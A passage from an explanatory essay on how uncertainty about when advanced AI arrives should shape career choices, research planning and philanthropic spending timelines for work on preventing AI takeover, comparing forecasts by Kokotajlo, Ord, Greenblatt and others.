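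China has a larger effect through the factor for good values, at least for Will. He thinks very few people are much more likely to end up with power if China leads, and that a smaller group is less likely to include anyone with good enough values. Using his 2035 figure for this factor in 2045 as well would shrink the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from about 60% to 14%. So most of his case against late arrival depends on a guess about how a Chinese government would use a decisive lead.

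Mia's low value for 2045 comes more from the last factor. She worries that AI could spread ideas that change people's values in ways they would not endorse. Will mentions her argument that a state with tight control over information might resist this better. If so, Chinese leadership would raise one factor while lowering others.

Mia's 30% estimate for a decisive Chinese lead in 2035 may also be too high, since China will probably still be making few advanced chips by then. A lower estimate would make AI arriving in 2035 look even better than AI arriving in 2027.

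### Different advice for workers and funders

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on early arrival, because they already know the problem and the people working on it. Most funders should not, because nobody can launch organisations and train staff quickly enough to make good use of tens of billions of dollars. Forethought therefore considers arrival in two to ten years the most important case for work on preventing AI takeover, with workers concentrating on the near end of that range and funders on the far end.

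Funders could also have much more to spend by 2035. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by roughly 10% to 25% a year. Growth at those rates from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035 would multiply its resources by two to six. A slower takeoff might also let funders use large numbers of AI systems as researchers, without the recruitment and training that people need.

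Since the note appeared in January, the time left before the end of 2027 has almost halved. That makes planning for the early scenario a poorer choice for anyone who still has to learn the subject. Funders, though, have moved faster than a reader of the note would expect. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone and approved a $10 million grant for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

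Grants that are approved quickly can still take time to produce results. Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, but will need time to build up its staff. If advanced AI arrives by 2027, extra computing power for existing teams looks like a better use of money, because a team can rent chips within weeks and use them without hiring anyone.

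### Is a two-year degree worth it?

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* uses a deliberately simple example to show how AI arrival dates affect a career choice. Someone could start work immediately or first take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036, but would give them no advantage after that.

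If AI arrives N years after the start of 2027, where N is between 2 and 10:

gain from the degree = 1.4 × (N − 2) − N = 0.4N − 2.8

If AI arrives at the end of 2033, taking the degree and skipping it have equal impact, because five years of work at 1.4 times the impact equal seven years without the degree. The degree reduces total impact by two years' worth if AI arrives at the end of 2028, and adds only 1.2 years' worth if AI arrives at the end of 2036 or later.

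A student whose median date is 2033 might therefore be indifferent, but the student's full probability distribution over arrival dates can still favor one option. The table assumes arrival near the middle of each period. Kokotajlo's probabilities are his early-2026 figures for presidential terms, and Ord's are rough estimates read from his forecast.

| AI arrives | Gain from the degree, in years of impact | Kokotajlo | Ord |
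|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | −1.0 | 28% | 10% |
| 2029–2032 | −1.2 | 35% | 20% |
| 2033–2036 | +0.4 | 13% | 15% |
| After 2036 | +1.2 | 24% | 55% |
| Expected gain | | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Ord's forecast favours the degree and Kokotajlo's favours starting work, both by the equivalent of about five months' work.

Multiplier then replaces arrival dates with the share of important decisions that fall in each period. Greenblatt endorsed roughly 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. The student would miss the first 15% but be 40% more effective during the next 45%, a gain worth 18%, so the degree comes out ahead by only three percentage points.

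The result reverses if earlier work has more leverage. If work before 2029 counts three times as much as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 counts a third as much, the four shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The student now misses 44% and gains only about 17%, so the degree would have to double their yearly impact to be worth taking.

According to the post, these weights may be completely wrong, since they come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question. But early work doesn't need a weight near three to rule out the degree. With Greenblatt's shares, the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 counts 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. The degree is therefore not worthwhile for anyone who thinks early work is even moderately more valuable, unless it would help them much more than the example assumes.

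### Ord's case for long projects

In his essay for Forethought, Ord agrees that the world should prepare for early arrival more than the probabilities alone suggest, because it would be least ready then. He urges governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for it. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk lean strongly towards early arrival, and may be betting on it rather than just hedging against it.

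Ord thinks they undervalue work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organisation, completing a doctorate or rising through a government department. These projects can grow far beyond what one person could do. Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

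Those examples are weak evidence about the typical long project, because Ord chose successes. His argument from probabilities is better. A project that produces results at the start of 2033 has about a 30% chance of being too late on his forecast, and 63% on Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast. To be a better choice than a project with immediate results, its results would have to be about 1.4 times as valuable on Ord's forecast and 2.7 times on Kokotajlo's, ignoring leverage.

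Some long projects would pass even the stricter test. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. He accepts that work done now has an extra advantage because the field is still small, and that this advantage can outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

Research may also be useful before it is finished. In *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov argues that even a very incomplete research agenda could guide the first AI systems able to continue it. This helps only if people can trust those systems and takeoff leaves the systems enough time to work. They would be much less help with an unfinished book or a government career that has barely begun.

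Expecting a late arrival also changes how people should campaign. Ord would tie plans less closely to the companies and officials who matter today, and would avoid warnings that could discredit the field if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

### Does effort count for more if AI arrives early?

In a forum reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt disagreed with its emphasis and argued that most people in the field should focus on early arrival. He reasoned that if AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will be greater, and planning is easier because the world will resemble today's. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks the reverse is less often true.

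The first reason looks sound, even after this year's surge in funding. If spending stays at $1.8 billion a year, the field will have spent about $4 billion between the start of 2025 and the end of 2027, and about $18.5 billion by the end of 2035. If each doubling of total spending also brings the same benefit, an extra dollar is worth about 4.5 times as much with arrival by 2027 as with arrival by 2035. That advantage applies only to money that has an effect by the end of 2027, which rules out most new organisations and nearly all training.

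Efforts to prevent AI takeover can be most valuable when the risk is neither very low nor very high. Suppose a project improves the odds of avoiding takeover by 10%, whatever those odds are. If the risk of takeover is 10%, the project cuts it by about 0.8 percentage points. The cut is 2.4 points at a risk of 50%, but only 0.5 at 95%, because success is then unlikely with or without the project. So early arrival favours this kind of work if it makes the danger serious, but not if it makes the situation nearly hopeless.

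Much of the technical research done to prepare for early arrival would probably still be useful if arrival comes later, as would the people who gain experience from it. But the field can't postpone everything else. A ten-year project that starts now would be nearly finished by 2035, while one that starts in 2030 would be only half finished.

Another commenter doubted that the field is hedging well, because it puts too much effort into solving alignment and too little into delaying AI. Researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time if AI arrives soon. The commenter had also seen almost no reports on how to solve other AI problems under short timelines. A funder may therefore support work that seems urgent but would finish too late to help in 2027.

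### Spending now or later

Donors also have to decide when to spend. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from July 2026, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should keep most of their money until takeoff begins. They think investments could grow 10- to 100-fold, and that donors could then pay AI workers instead of struggling to hire people. They say this plan could go wrong if donors' values change while they wait, if other people's money fills the best opportunities, or if good philanthropy depends on practical experience that AI can't speed up. They think the case is much weaker for small donors.

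A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from a platform that makes quick grants, recommends 30% to 50%. In its example, a donor has $1 billion, equal to half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until that grows to $10 billion, but donors who hold shares in AI companies are by then giving $1 trillion a year, the donor's money is only 1% of the total.

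The saver's share of the total shrinks because people who give little today are expected to start giving. High returns alone wouldn't shrink it, since the share would stay the same if everyone's money grew tenfold. The argument therefore depends on whether those donors keep their promises and can sell their stock. Manifund also objects that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment sounds much like letting AI take over.

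The argument for saving is weakest if AI arrives in 2027. In its own note, Forethought expects a fast takeoff in that case, with little time to use human-level AI workers before superintelligence. If AI arrives in 2035, a slower takeoff would suit saving better, but donors would first have to pass up good opportunities for nine years.

*We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that money spent in 2026 can achieve things that money spent in 2028 cannot, partly because candidates and officials are still forming their views on AI. The midterm elections it referred to are already over. Coefficient Giving also thinks money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

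*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* offers a compromise for donors who can't tell whether early or late gifts do more good. A donor certain that AI would arrive in five years would give 20% of the starting sum each year, and one certain that it would arrive in ten would give 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, the donor splits the money evenly between these plans, giving 15% of the starting sum a year for five years and then 5% a year for the next five.

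Under the same method, how fast to give money away depends heavily on the forecast. In the earlier example, where AI could arrive after one, five or 14 years, the early-leaning forecaster would give away 58% of the money in the first year and the late-leaning forecaster 16%. Even 16% is far above MacAskill's 5% by the end of 2029. The model leaves out investment returns, which its author expects to be about 5% a year after inflation. One commenter thought AI funds might earn 50% to 100%, but the author replied that a few excellent years are poor evidence that such returns will continue.

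Both sides like spending that makes later giving easier. MacAskill thinks this will often be the best use of money now, and Manifund adds that ordinary grants have much the same effect, because they help organisations grow and they show donors what works. Training more grantmakers is an obvious example. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field within several years, but very few people can find and check projects for them. The piece is a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, which therefore has a reason to stress the shortage, though the foundation also says staff time is the main limit on its own work. A grantmaker hired in early 2027 could help move money that year and, if AI arrives in 2035, would have eight years' experience of judging which projects succeed by then.
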